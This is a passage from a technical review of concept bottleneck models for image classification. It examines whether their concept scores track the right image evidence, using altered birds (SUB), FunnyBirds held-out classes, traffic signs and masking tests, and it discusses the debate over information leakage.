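Ngo and colleagues reran SUB without a threshold between "present" and "absent". For each image, they checked whether the model scored the new value (say, a grey wing) higher than the species' usual value. They ran the same check on real photographs of the species, where the usual value should normally score higher.

The comparison covers three models. The joint reader is one network that predicts all attributes from the whole bird. The isolated readers are separate networks, each of which receives only a crop of one body region. The prototype model learns a template for each attribute and scores the attribute by the part of the image that best matches the template.

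| Model | New value ranked higher, SUB images | Same value ranked higher, real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated readers | 55.9% | 13.9% | 42.0 points |
| Joint reader | 44.4% | 15.8% | 28.6 points |
| Prototype model | 60.1% | 31.6% | 28.5 points |

The prototype model has the best result before correction, but it also preferred the substituted value almost a third of the time on real photographs, where the bird usually did not have it. Once the rate on real photographs is subtracted, the isolated readers lead clearly, and the prototype model does no better than the joint reader. The subtraction is crude because the photographs are not matched to the generated images and Ngo and colleagues did not check whether each photograph showed the usual value. They also decided on this test after seeing their other results.

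Isolating the readers helped only with substitutions outside the head. For those, the isolated readers followed the change in 71.9% of images, compared with 52.5% for the joint reader and 62.0% for the prototype model. For substitutions on the head, they followed it in only 33.2%, about the same as the joint reader and far below the prototype model's 57.3%. A single reader predicts 112 attributes from the whole head, so it can still infer one head feature from another.

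Eye colour accounts for much of the gap for head features. The isolated readers almost never followed a change of eye colour (0.3%). The prototype model did so in 77.5% of images, but it also preferred the substituted colour in 65.8% of real photographs, so most of its apparent success depends little on the eye in the picture.

Ngo and colleagues also tested base species that the models had not seen in training. The joint reader followed the substitution in 45.7% of those images, almost the same as for familiar species. It could not have memorized concept lists for unseen species, so recalling a species' own list cannot fully explain the failures. The network could still be reporting features of similar species, inferring one feature from others, or failing to see the changed feature.

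### Models that match pictures with phrases

Bader and colleagues also tested six networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families, the kind that CBMs without human concept labels rely on. These networks don't naturally give yes-or-no answers, so each one chose the best-fitting phrase from all values of the attribute, plus "none". With *n* values, a random choice is right with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which averages 9.3% over SUB. People scored 92.4% when given the same choices.

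The networks chose the new value in 39.2% (the smaller CLIP) to 46.8% (EVA-CLIP) of cases. These figures are similar to those of the CBMs but not directly comparable, because chance is 9.3% here and a CBM could answer each concept separately. The networks named the original value in 18–27% of cases, two to three times the chance rate, which Bader and colleagues describe as a form of hallucination. Still, all six networks chose the new value more often than the old one, whereas the standard CBMs reported the old one more often. EVA-CLIP named the new value about twice as often as the old and chose neither in roughly 30% of cases. Those errors may have nothing to do with the species.

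It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from the new combination. A fair comparison would use the same multiple-choice question on unaltered birds, but the reported CUB scores average over many "absent" labels. On that measure, the six networks reach about 78%, against 73% for random choice. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that on ordinary CUB photographs, InternVL3, a successor to the model that filtered SUB, named colours correctly in 47% of cases and patterns in 50%. Colour accuracy ranged from 29% for the upperparts to 85% for the eyes. That test used other questions and another model, but it shows that a model can score in the forties even on unaltered birds.

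### Question-answering models and the filter

SUB is a weak test of models similar to InternVL-2.5, which was used to filter its images. InternVL-2.5 would score 100% on the filter's question, because the researchers kept only images for which it had answered correctly. Related models may also have an advantage. The filter removed 654 of the 1,485 pairings as well. A pairing could fail because the generator did not draw the new feature or because InternVL-2.5 did not recognize it on that bird. In the second case, the filter removed combinations for which a question-answering model relies on the bird's usual appearance rather than the image.

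The filter strengthens the result for the CBMs. In the images that passed it, the change was clear enough for another model to identify with high confidence and for people to identify 94% of the time, so the CBMs' failures are hard to attribute to subtle changes.

The 2026 reruns do not fill the gap, because Alshami and colleagues used SUB only on CBMs trained with concept labels, and Ngo and colleagues say they did not test concept readers built on vision-language models. The closest evidence comes from a different set of altered animals. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three small multimodal models (versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4) on pictures of animals with, for example, the wrong number of legs, and all three scored near zero.

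Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal representations had lost this information. They trained a decoder to redraw pictures from those representations, using only unaltered real-world images so that it could not learn about the alterations. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93–98% of cases. The models had therefore encoded the altered number but still gave the usual one in their answers.

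Leg count is a much coarser feature than throat colour, and these models don't have a concept bottleneck. But the experiment shows why a wrong concept report on SUB does not prove that the network failed to detect the feature. A concept predictor could encode evidence for a black crown internally and still give more weight to the rest of the Blue Jay when computing the score.

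## What happens when a whole class is a new combination of known parts?

SUB's generated pictures may be partly causing the wrong concepts, and its altered birds belong to no class, so nobody can check how the wrong concepts affect the final answer. Ngo and colleagues avoided both problems by using FunnyBirds. In FunnyBirds, the same program renders the training and test images, and every new combination of parts is a class with its own row in the concept-to-class table.

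### Ten new birds made of familiar parts

Ngo and colleagues held out ten of the 50 classes. To choose them, they went through the classes in random order and held one out if every variant of every part still appeared in the remaining classes, stopping at ten. They trained on 12,000 images of the other 40 classes and tested on 2,100 images of the ten held-out classes. They repeated this with three random orders and averaged the results.

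Four of the designs compared read the parts from the whole image. The joint CBM, called "joint" here because the parts share a network, has five outputs, one for each part. It is trained only to predict the parts, and the table replaces a learned label predictor, so no label loss pushes extra information into the concepts. The CEM also learns to name the forty familiar classes. The prototype model matches learned templates, as in the SUB comparison, and is a simplified version of the one in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2020). The whole-image readers are five separate networks, one for each part, each given the whole image.

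All four use the same table to turn parts into a class, so each could recognize a new bird if it identified the parts correctly.

### From part readings to a certificate

A table that lists every class can also show when the parts read so far are not enough to identify the class. In the earlier toy example, species A has a red beak and a striped wing, species B a yellow beak and a plain wing, and species C a red beak and a plain wing.

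| Parts read | Species that fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| red beak, wing not found | A and C | no certificate |
| yellow beak, striped wing | none | no certificate |
| red beak, plain wing | C | certificate for C |
| red beak, striped wing | A | certificate for A |

Formally, let *O* be the set of parts for which the model gives a reading, v̂ⱼ the reading for part *j*, and *C*ⱼ(*y*) the values that the table allows for part *j* in class *y*. The compatible classes are

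*D* = { *y* : v̂ⱼ ∈ *C*ⱼ(*y*) for every part *j* in *O* },

and the model issues a certificate only if *D* contains exactly one class. If the table and all the readings are correct, the true class is always in *D*, so a certificate can name no other. Every wrong certificate therefore contains at least one misread part.

This procedure doesn't check the readings against the picture, so the model that bases its wing reading on the beak will classify a species C bird as species A.

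Two measures describe how well certificates work: coverage, the share of images that receive one, and certified risk, the share of certificates that are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the same measures for classifiers that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. Its method sets the confidence threshold so that the risk stays below a chosen limit with high probability. That guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold, and images of new classes do not. A FunnyBirds certificate has no statistical guarantee and means only that the readings fit one row of the table.

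### Nine wrong certificates in ten

These are the results on the ten new classes:

| Model | Certified risk | Coverage | Accuracy, ten new classes as options | Accuracy, all fifty as options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 93.3% | 46% | 68.1% | 8.7% |
| CEM | 94.2% | 46% | 68.5% | 10.1% |
| Prototype model | 79.4% | 29% | 79.0% | 49.9% |
| Whole-image readers | 33.0% | 32% | 81.2% | 51.2% |

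For every 100 pictures of new birds, the joint CBM issued about 46 certificates, of which about three were right. The quality of the pictures doesn't explain these errors. Hesse and colleagues tested a human expert, who identified 97.4% of the birds in the FunnyBirds test set. Networks that each saw only a crop of their own part were wrong in 0.4% of their certificates, which a later section discusses.

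Larger networks did not help the joint CBM. Its certified risk was 89% with ResNet-50, a deeper version of the same architecture, and 96% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It was 95% with CLIP's image encoder, which Ngo and colleagues trained further on FunnyBirds.

Selecting the joint CBM's most confident predictions increased its error. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proposes that a concept model abstain when its uncertainty about the concepts makes the answer too uncertain. But when Ngo and colleagues ranked the joint CBM's predictions for new birds by the class probability derived from its concept probabilities, the most confident tenth were all wrong. Confidence was informative for the whole-image readers, whose error was 24% on the most confident half of the images and 12% on the most confident quarter.

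### Why zero-shot accuracy looks fine

Researchers have often measured zero-shot learning, the recognition of classes without training images, by letting the model choose only among the new classes. By that measure, the four models got 68–81% right, with the joint CBM at 68%, while guessing would get 10%. These scores don't show that almost all of one model's certificates are wrong.

The two results are compatible because the two tests include different sets of classes to choose from. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model reads four parts of a class 24 bird correctly but mistakes its wing for that of the familiar class 10, the only part in which the two classes differ. If only the ten new classes are available, class 24 fits four of the five readings and will usually win. If all fifty are available, class 10 fits all five and gets the certificate.

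Ngo and colleagues also restricted the certificates to the new classes. The joint CBM could then certify only 4.8% of the images, and a quarter of those certificates were wrong. Its readings almost never matched any new class's row exactly, so most of its zero-shot accuracy came from inexact matches. With all fifty classes available, 99.8% of the wrong certificates from a retrained joint CBM named a familiar class, compared with about 82% if they had been spread evenly over the 49 wrong classes.

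This problem is older than concept bottlenecks. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, tested the attribute method of Lampert and colleagues on ten animal classes without training images. It got 51.1% right when it could choose only among those ten and 2.4% when the forty familiar animals were also options. On 50 new CUB species, its accuracy fell from 38.8% to 4.0%. None of the five methods tested got more than 13.2% right on either dataset when familiar classes were also options. Chao and colleagues attribute this to scores that favour familiar classes in general. The FunnyBirds certificates show a more specific failure, because a certificate does not compare scores. A familiar class can win only if the model's readings match it on every part that has a reading.

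### Which parts go wrong

On familiar classes, the joint CBM identified each part correctly in 94–99% of images. On the new classes, it identified the wing correctly in 81% of images, the eyes in 77%, the beak in 72% and the tail in only 26%, although every part variant in them had appeared in training. The tail has nine variants, so each occurs in only four or five of the forty familiar classes on average. This may make the tail especially easy to infer from the rest of the bird and hard to learn separately.

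Part of this could be an artefact of how FunnyBirds is built. About 41% of its training images lack at least one part. Hesse and colleagues included such images so that a bird with a part removed would not look unfamiliar to a network, and they counted every class that fit the remaining parts as correct. Ngo and colleagues trained the four whole-image designs with class-level labels, so even when a bird's wing was missing, a network had to report the wing its class normally has, and could only infer it from the other parts. Most of the test images come from the same collection, so many of them also lack parts, and in those the visible parts of a new bird identify its class only 28% of the time.

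Missing parts in the test images are not the main problem, which answers half of this objection. On complete birds from familiar classes, the joint CBM certified 97% of the images, and 6% of those certificates were wrong. On complete birds from new classes, it certified 51% of the images, and 90% of those certificates were wrong. Even when the tail was in view, it identified a new bird's tail correctly only 24% of the time.

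The other half concerns training, where labels for parts not visible in the image may have taught the network to infer them. Ngo and colleagues retrained the joint CBM with labels for visible parts only and ignored its readings for parts that a separate network could not find in the image. The labels matter a good deal, but 60% of the model's certificates were still wrong without their influence.

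### Are the errors copied from familiar birds?

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) warned in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* that a model learning "furry" from brown animals may learn "brown" instead, and that such correlated cues may fail in new categories.

Ngo and colleagues first checked the joint CBM's wrong readings for signs that it relied on such cues. They counted a wrong reading as copied if it was the variant that most often occurs with some other part of the bird in the familiar classes. By this count, 75% of the wrong readings were copied.

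The 75% figure needs to be compared with the chance level, which is high. When a bird's eyes are misread, they can only be mistaken for two other variants, and each of the bird's four other parts usually appears with one particular eye variant. An error that has nothing to do with copying will therefore often look like a copy. If wrong readings followed how common each variant is, 60% of them would count as copies. We can roughly estimate the share of real copies by assuming that a fraction *q* of the errors are real copies and the rest match by chance. Then *q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.75, so *q* is about 0.38. Counting only visible parts, where the figures are 71.5% and 54.6%, gives nearly the same answer.

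The certificates give further evidence that the errors fit together. The 50 classes use only 50 of the 2,592 possible birds, so a random list of five parts would match a class less than 2% of the time. On complete new birds, the joint CBM's readings singled out one class 51% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the model can withhold uncertain readings and, when it reads most parts correctly, stays close to a real class. But certified risk was also 94–97% for new classes that differ from every familiar class in at least two parts. To certify a familiar class for one of these birds, a model must misread or leave out every part that distinguishes the two classes, and every reading it gives must fit the wrong class.

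### Hiding one part and rereading another

A more direct test is to hide the part a model may be using to infer another part. For example, a new bird might have wing 5 and a tail that, among the familiar classes, occurs most often with wing 2. Ngo and colleagues record whether the model identifies the wing as wing 2, then paint the tail grey and test it again. The change should make the model predict wing 2 less often if it infers the wing from the tail, but will make no difference if it relies only on the wing.

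For parts *i* and *j*, the shortcut index is

λ(*j* ← *i*) = P(v̂ⱼ = *u*) − P(v̂ⱼ = *u* | part *i* painted grey),

where *u* is the variant of part *j* that most often accompanies this bird's variant of part *i* in the familiar classes. The calculation uses only images that show both parts and in which *u* is the wrong answer. The direction matters, since a tail may give away the wing more than the wing gives away the tail.

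Across the three splits, 2,325 images met the conditions for the test that hides the tail and reads the wing. The joint CBM predicted the wing that usually goes with the tail 4.0 percentage points more often when the tail was visible than when it was hidden, a net change of about 93 images. Averaged over all 20 ordered pairs of the five parts, λ was 0.055 for the joint CBM, 0.048 for the CEM and 0.036 for the prototype model. For readers given only their own part, it was practically zero (−0.004).

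Hiding one part removed about two fifths of the joint CBM's answers that gave the suspected wrong variant. The average drop was only 5.5 points, small beside a certified risk of 93%, because the model gave that variant in only 12–16% of the eligible cases to begin with. The index can also miss copying. If the tail and the beak both point to wing 2, a network can still infer wing 2 from the beak when the tail is hidden. The remaining three fifths may include both this kind of copying and ordinary confusion between similar wings, which the experiment does not separate.

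### Risk without much copying

The results for whole-image readers count against the view that copying causes the wrong certificates. Their average λ was below 0.02, yet a third of their certificates were wrong. After the same retraining on visible parts that brought the joint CBM to 60%, 5.6% of their certificates were wrong. That is still about ten times the risk of readers that see only their own part, although λ was at most 0.008.

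Copying was rare on average, with one large exception. In the retrained whole-image readers, λ was between 0.06 and 0.10 for reading the tail with the wing hidden, and no higher than 0.026 for any other pair. The tail was also the part these models misread most, accounting for 66% of their misreadings.

Copying from other parts when the networks read an image still cannot explain most of their errors. Ngo and colleagues showed the same trained networks only a window around each part, three times the part's size, and painted everything else grey. This removed much of the rest of the bird, but certified risk fell only from 5.6% to 4.5%. The window still contained some neighbouring parts, so a little copying could have continued.

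They also used Grad-CAM, which estimates which regions of an image contributed most to a prediction. The most important point lay on the right part for 86% of correct readings and 30% of wrong ones. For wrong readings, it lay on another of the five parts in only 14% of cases, and in most of the remaining cases it was on the body or the background. Grad-CAM maps can also be diffuse simply because the network is uncertain, and the misread parts were often small in the picture.

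Ngo and colleagues do not identify the cause. One explanation consistent with these results is that the shortcut keeps the network from learning the part properly during training. If a network can predict the tail correctly from the rest of the bird, training puts little pressure on it to learn what each tail looks like, so it would recognize tails poorly even when the misleading parts are gone. The networks that Heidemann and colleagues trained on two shapes that always appeared together similarly learned one shape well and the other hardly at all. If so, a low λ shows that a model is not inferring one part from another on a given image, but it does not show that the model has learned to recognize the part.

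### Real traffic signs

FunnyBirds are cartoons with randomly combined parts, whereas certain parts of real traffic signs belong together by design. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) collected street-level photographs from around the world and labelled 313 classes of sign. They note that regulatory signs in European countries are typically circular with a red border. A network can therefore learn a good deal about the pictogram, the symbol in the middle, from the frame around it.

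Ngo and colleagues described each sign by its shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text, which gave 244 combinations. They held out 49 combinations at a time and kept every individual value in training. The signs had 141 different pictograms, far more than any bird part had variants. They left out signs that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image, so the models did not have to learn to fill in missing parts as they did with FunnyBirds.

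Ngo and colleagues first derived the table from the names of the signs, then compared it with photographs and corrected 728 of its 2,000 entries. The corrected table worked well on familiar combinations, where every model certified 94–97% of the signs and was wrong about 1% of the time.

On new combinations, the joint CBM certified 42% of the signs, and 99.8% of those certificates were wrong. Choosing one of the 244 combinations at random would be right slightly more often, about 0.4% of the time. Separate readers that each saw the whole sign were wrong in 92% of their certificates, and readers that each saw only the frame or the middle of the sign were wrong in 67%.

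The joint CBM identified the pictogram correctly on 98% of familiar signs and 30% of new ones. Of its wrong pictograms, 84% had appeared with the sign's actual frame in training, compared with the 18% expected if errors had depended only on how common each pictogram is. This gap is much wider than the one for FunnyBirds (75% versus 60%), partly because accidental matches are much less likely when a part has 141 possible values. This result, which comes from photographs, is the clearest sign of copying in the study.

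Two other features of the test add to the failure rate. Nearly every held-out sign differs from some other sign in only one property, so a single misreading is enough to produce a wrong certificate. In 54% of the joint CBM's wrong certificates, the certified sign differed from the true sign only in its pictogram. Many pictograms are also rare. The joint CBM misread 21% of pictograms with more than 259 training examples and well over half of the rarer ones.

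Rarity alone does not explain the errors. Ngo and colleagues also divided the new signs by whether the pictogram had ever appeared on a sign of that shape in training. The joint CBM's error rate differed by 70 percentage points between the two groups. The difference was 26 points for readers given the frame and the middle separately, which had to learn the same rare pictograms. It shrank to 8 points when they narrowed the view of the middle to exclude the slanted edges of triangular and diamond-shaped signs. This suggests that even these readers had been using the sign's shape to help identify its pictogram.

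## In ordinary images, does the evidence for a concept come from the right place?

The traffic-sign readers that used a sign's shape to identify its pictogram were wrong in only about 1% of their certificates on familiar combinations. Researchers therefore can't tell from accuracy on familiar images where a concept score gets its evidence. Instead, they alter or cover one region of an ordinary image and record which concept scores change.

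The first attempts used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the map for "wing pattern" in CUB photographs covered the whole bird, and that three different saliency methods all missed the leg for "leg color". They also suspected that saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often a box around the map's highest point contained the labelled body part. Standard CBMs scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on the underlying network. In one example, removing a bird's head lowered the probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

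CUB seems to be an especially bad case. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports a score of this kind on six datasets for a concept model trained without any objective about image regions. The model scored 18% on CUB, 33% on FunnyBirds and 65% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

### Three ways to disturb the rest of the picture

Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines it. A model satisfies locality if nothing outside that region affects the concept's score. They measure violations in three ways.

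**Adversarial change.** Keep the local region of concept *j* fixed and search for the pixel values elsewhere that move its score the most. The measure is the average over all *k* concepts,

(1/*k*) Σ max |*g*(*x*′)ⱼ − *g*(*x*)ⱼ|,

where each maximum runs over images *x*′ that agree with *x* on the region of concept *j*. A value of 0 means that the surroundings have no influence, and a value of 1 means that they can reverse every score completely. Raman and colleagues call this "locality leakage", although it is not the leakage of label information.

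**Swapping** replaces the whole image with another from the dataset that has the same value for concept *j*, and again takes the largest change in the concept's score. This uses only realistic images, but it does not isolate the effect of the surroundings. Two birds may both have the label "black wing" while one wing is in shadow or out of view, so the score can change because of differences inside the concept's region.

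**Masking** tests how much a concept's score changes when the concept's own region is painted over, and how much the same score changes when an unrelated concept's region is painted over instead. A grounded score should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

### Shapes that give nothing away

Raman and colleagues first ran tests on simple generated images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts describe which shape is at each position. The shapes are independent, so a network can't use the shape at one position to predict the shape at another.

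Raman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, all of which got every concept right. Adversarial change was at least 0.4 in every setting and above 0.9 for all the seven-layer networks. Deeper networks generally did worse. Their larger size does not explain this, since seven-layer networks still reached 1.0 when the number of parameters was held constant, and also when the networks' final units responded to equally large areas of the image. In small fully connected networks, extra layers did not increase adversarial change, and results varied widely between training runs.

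Two established measures of concept purity, which compare concept scores with true concept labels, gave nearly the same results for the shallow and deep networks. These measures cannot detect this sensitivity because they don't involve changing the image.

Carefully chosen pixel changes can fool many kinds of image classifiers, so a high adversarial change shows that the surroundings can move a concept's score, but not that they normally determine it. The seven-layer CBM had an adversarial change of 1.000, yet on the same kind of images, masking the right shape moved its score by 0.500 and masking a wrong one moved it by only 0.052. The CEM had a lower adversarial change (0.724) but barely distinguished the right shape from a wrong one (0.380 and 0.355). These masking figures need some caution because Raman and colleagues also write that they did not run the masking test on the generated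 images. If the figures are correct, the model that looks worst under attack looks best under masking, and masking is closer to what happens when a branch hides part of a bird.

### Covering the right part or a wrong one

For CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around a body part, up to 30% of the image width from its centre, except for pixels closer to another part. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, they blacked out the object's box. The figures are average changes in the concept score, which runs from 0 to 1. ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors.

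| Dataset and model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For every model on CUB, masking the right part had almost the same effect as masking a wrong one. The standard CBM did somewhat better on COCO, where objects appear in more varied combinations than bird parts do.

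Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as more promising for locality, but the table gives little support for this. A small number is good in the second column, but in the first it means that the score depends little on the evidence for its own concept. ProbCBM has the best ratio on COCO, yet hiding an object changed that object's score by only 0.024 on average.

The small absolute values on CUB are less informative than the lack of difference between the columns, because most concepts are absent from any given bird, and covering a black wing should not change a "red wing" score that is already near zero. A separate test avoids this problem by using only tail concepts that the model predicted with at least 75% confidence. Even masks large enough to distort the picture badly changed these predictions little. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave similar results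 on CUB.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), as cited by Saralajew and colleagues, found that label-free CBMs' concept scores keep 87–90% of their value when the concept's region is deleted, which is consistent with the label-free row.

### How much of the species is in the concept scores?

Saralajew and colleagues studied the same problem by testing how well species can be identified from what is visible in each photograph. They trained three kinds of classifier on the image-level concept labels alone. The best one reached 37.5% accuracy, whereas concept bottleneck models (CBMs) commonly exceed 70%.

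A network can exceed this figure, because the image-level labels contain mistakes and the network can detect gradations that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues use the figure as a rough reference, then look for where the additional accuracy comes from.

Some of the information a concept embedding model (CEM) uses to predict species bypasses its concept scores. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, was trained to predict the species from those scores. With class-level labels, the CEM got 76.9% right and the probe 69.7%. With image-level labels, the gap was wider, at 67.5% against 52.2%. Another probe, trained on the CEM's concept vectors, recovered nearly all of the difference, so the missing information was in those vectors, which users don't see.

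The rest is in the concept scores themselves. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues trained models only to predict concepts and varied how much of the image each feature depended on. ResNet50 combines information from most or all of the 224-pixel-wide image, while each feature in a BagNet depends on only a small square patch.

| What each feature sees | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
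|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the species information therefore seems to come from features that span more than one patch. But part of the drop occurs because very small patches cannot show a shape or a pattern, and because a BagNet differs from ResNet50 in more than its field of view.

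Even after the fall to 43%, the patches must still be supplying cues to the species that affect the concept scores, because the model's concept accuracy of 90.4% is well above the roughly 82% that the photographs themselves support. The 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, but it comes from training on class-level labels, and the same design trained on image-level labels gave 25%.

Training on the species at the same time restored more of this information. In the 33-pixel model, it raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

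### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

A patch-based model shows where those cues are, because each concept score is the highest value in any patch and can be traced to an exact place without a saliency method. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that place lay within about 34 pixels of the labelled body part. They counted only cases where the part was visible, the worker was fairly sure that the concept was present, and the model also predicted it.

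| Part the concept describes | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts of the body, wing and tail. A bird's head is very distinctive, so even with a 33-pixel window, the model can identify the species from the head and predict the whole concept list from that.

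The low figures for wings and tails overstate the problem somewhat, because CUB marks each part with a single point, and a patch on a long wing or tail can be more than 34 pixels from that point. This limitation can't explain the differences between the two columns, because both use the same points. A stricter test compared concepts that name the same property of two different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat. The evidence was closer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with image-level labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

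Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, warn that experiments using only class-level labels can make CBMs look incapable of using the right evidence. The table supports this warning for the body and wing, but hardly for the tail and legs.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested models trained on class-level labels by blurring the part that each concept describes. In the patch-based model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

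Blurring the right part lowered the CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, by 0.034. Blurring an unrelated part lowered them by about 0.031, and masking a random place lowered them by about 0.017. The scores may have changed so little partly because a probability very close to 1 can stay there while the evidence behind it weakens. But blurring the right part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In those cases, a user comparing the explanations before and after blurring would see nearly the same concept scores but a different species.

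### When looking elsewhere is reasonable

Inferring a hidden part from the rest of the bird can be reasonable, as with the crow's tail, and when the part is covered, a model has no other way to predict it. Raman and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to do this from CUB photographs in which the tail is hidden. A model could use the tail when it is visible and infer it otherwise. On a familiar bird, that model's prediction would stay the same when the tail was covered, so an unchanged score doesn't prove poor grounding.

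However, the tested models differed from such a reader in other ways. If the tail is visible, covering another part should not change the reader's tail score. But the standard CBM's scores on CUB changed about as much when the mask covered an unrelated part as when it covered the relevant one. The patch-based model trained on class-level labels relied on the head even though the part in question was visible.

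The CEM's scores barely change, which is harder to interpret. The model could be judging each part from the part itself, or always inferring it from many redundant cues. SUB's images of birds with one feature replaced can help distinguish these explanations. On those images, the CEM that Alshami and colleagues trained reported the removed feature more often than the visible new one, which a model relying on the part itself would not do.

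### Does a concept model need some leakage?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary because real concept lists are usually incomplete. If the list has no concept for scales, for example, a CBM will struggle to identify reptiles unless it receives the missing information some other way.

The argument distinguishes harmful leakage from a benign kind. Write *C* for the true concepts, *X* for the image and *Y* for the label, and let I(*A*; *B* | *D*) be the information that *B* adds about *A* once *D* is known. Suppose the representation of each concept *i* splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which a user's correction overwrites, and a remainder *R*ᵢ. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

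- **Sufficiency:** I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainders together hold everything in the image that helps with the label and that the concepts leave out.
- **Localization:** I(*Y*; C̄ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ), where −*i* stands for all the other concepts and Ĉ for their representations in the model. What concept *i* contributes to the label is in C̄ᵢ, where a correction can reach it.

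To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that penalizes the model if it still gets the label wrong when every concept is set to its true value and the remainder is unchanged.

The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. A strict CBM with independent training identified 47.6% of the birds. Another model had the same 22 concept units plus 500 unnamed units, and was trained with the extra loss. It identified 73.3% of the birds, predicted the concepts about as well as the strict CBM, and responded better to corrections. Without the extra loss, some leaky models, including a large one of this kind, hardly benefited from corrections.

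The two label predictors also gave weight to similar concepts. For each species, the leaky and strict models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a more direct check. They replace the unnamed information with a value that does not depend on the image and count how often the predicted label stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task the concepts contain enough information to solve. They also point out that a model can respond well to corrections while still depending heavily on unnamed information.

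Researchers disagree about what an explanation should give its user. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) treats leakage as a threat to interpretability and proposes ways to measure it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems only half right. A strict CBM with a short list can't explain why the bird is a certain species, but its concept values fully explain why the model chose that species. Leakage makes the model more accurate, but the concepts no longer fully explain its choice.

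CUB's list counts as incomplete with the image-level labels, which do not identify every species, but not with the class-level labels, which do. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage on CUB may be benign, but they want to know where the extra information comes from before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts.

### Which uses survive

If we accept this defence, a concept explanation can still give part of the reason for a prediction. A user can learn that "black wing" counted towards "crow", as long as they know that unnamed information counted too. A concept score can also serve as a guess about what a familiar species normally looks like, even if the part is hidden in the image.

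Correcting a model's concepts can still work, but only if the model has learned to respond to corrections. The evidence for this comes from familiar species and simulated users. On CUB, the simulated corrections use the concept values typical of the species, which may differ from what a person can see in the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that corrections to current concept models are less dependable when the images come from a different distribution than the training data.

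The defence does not support the claim that the model detected a striped wing. "Localization" in its definition refers to a place in the model's representation, not in the picture. A unit that predicts the wing from the beak can meet both conditions on familiar birds, because their beaks and wings carry the same information. Espinosa Zarlenga regards shortcuts as a legitimate concern but a general problem of neural networks, and does not try to address the concern.

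It also doesn't solve the problem of recognizing a new class from its description. The concept-to-class table has a row for a new species but no entries for the 500 unnamed units. The model learns how these units relate to the label only from species in the training set, so the more it relies on them, the less a correct description of a new bird can help.

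## Under what conditions do learned concepts recombine?

Concept models sometimes succeed on new combinations. The digit model trained on both the digit labels and the correct rule scored 0.97 on the kind of pair missing from its training data. Researchers studying compositional generalization, mostly with rendered objects, have tried to find out why models succeed in cases like this but fail on birds and traffic signs.

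### How much a new combination shares with a familiar one

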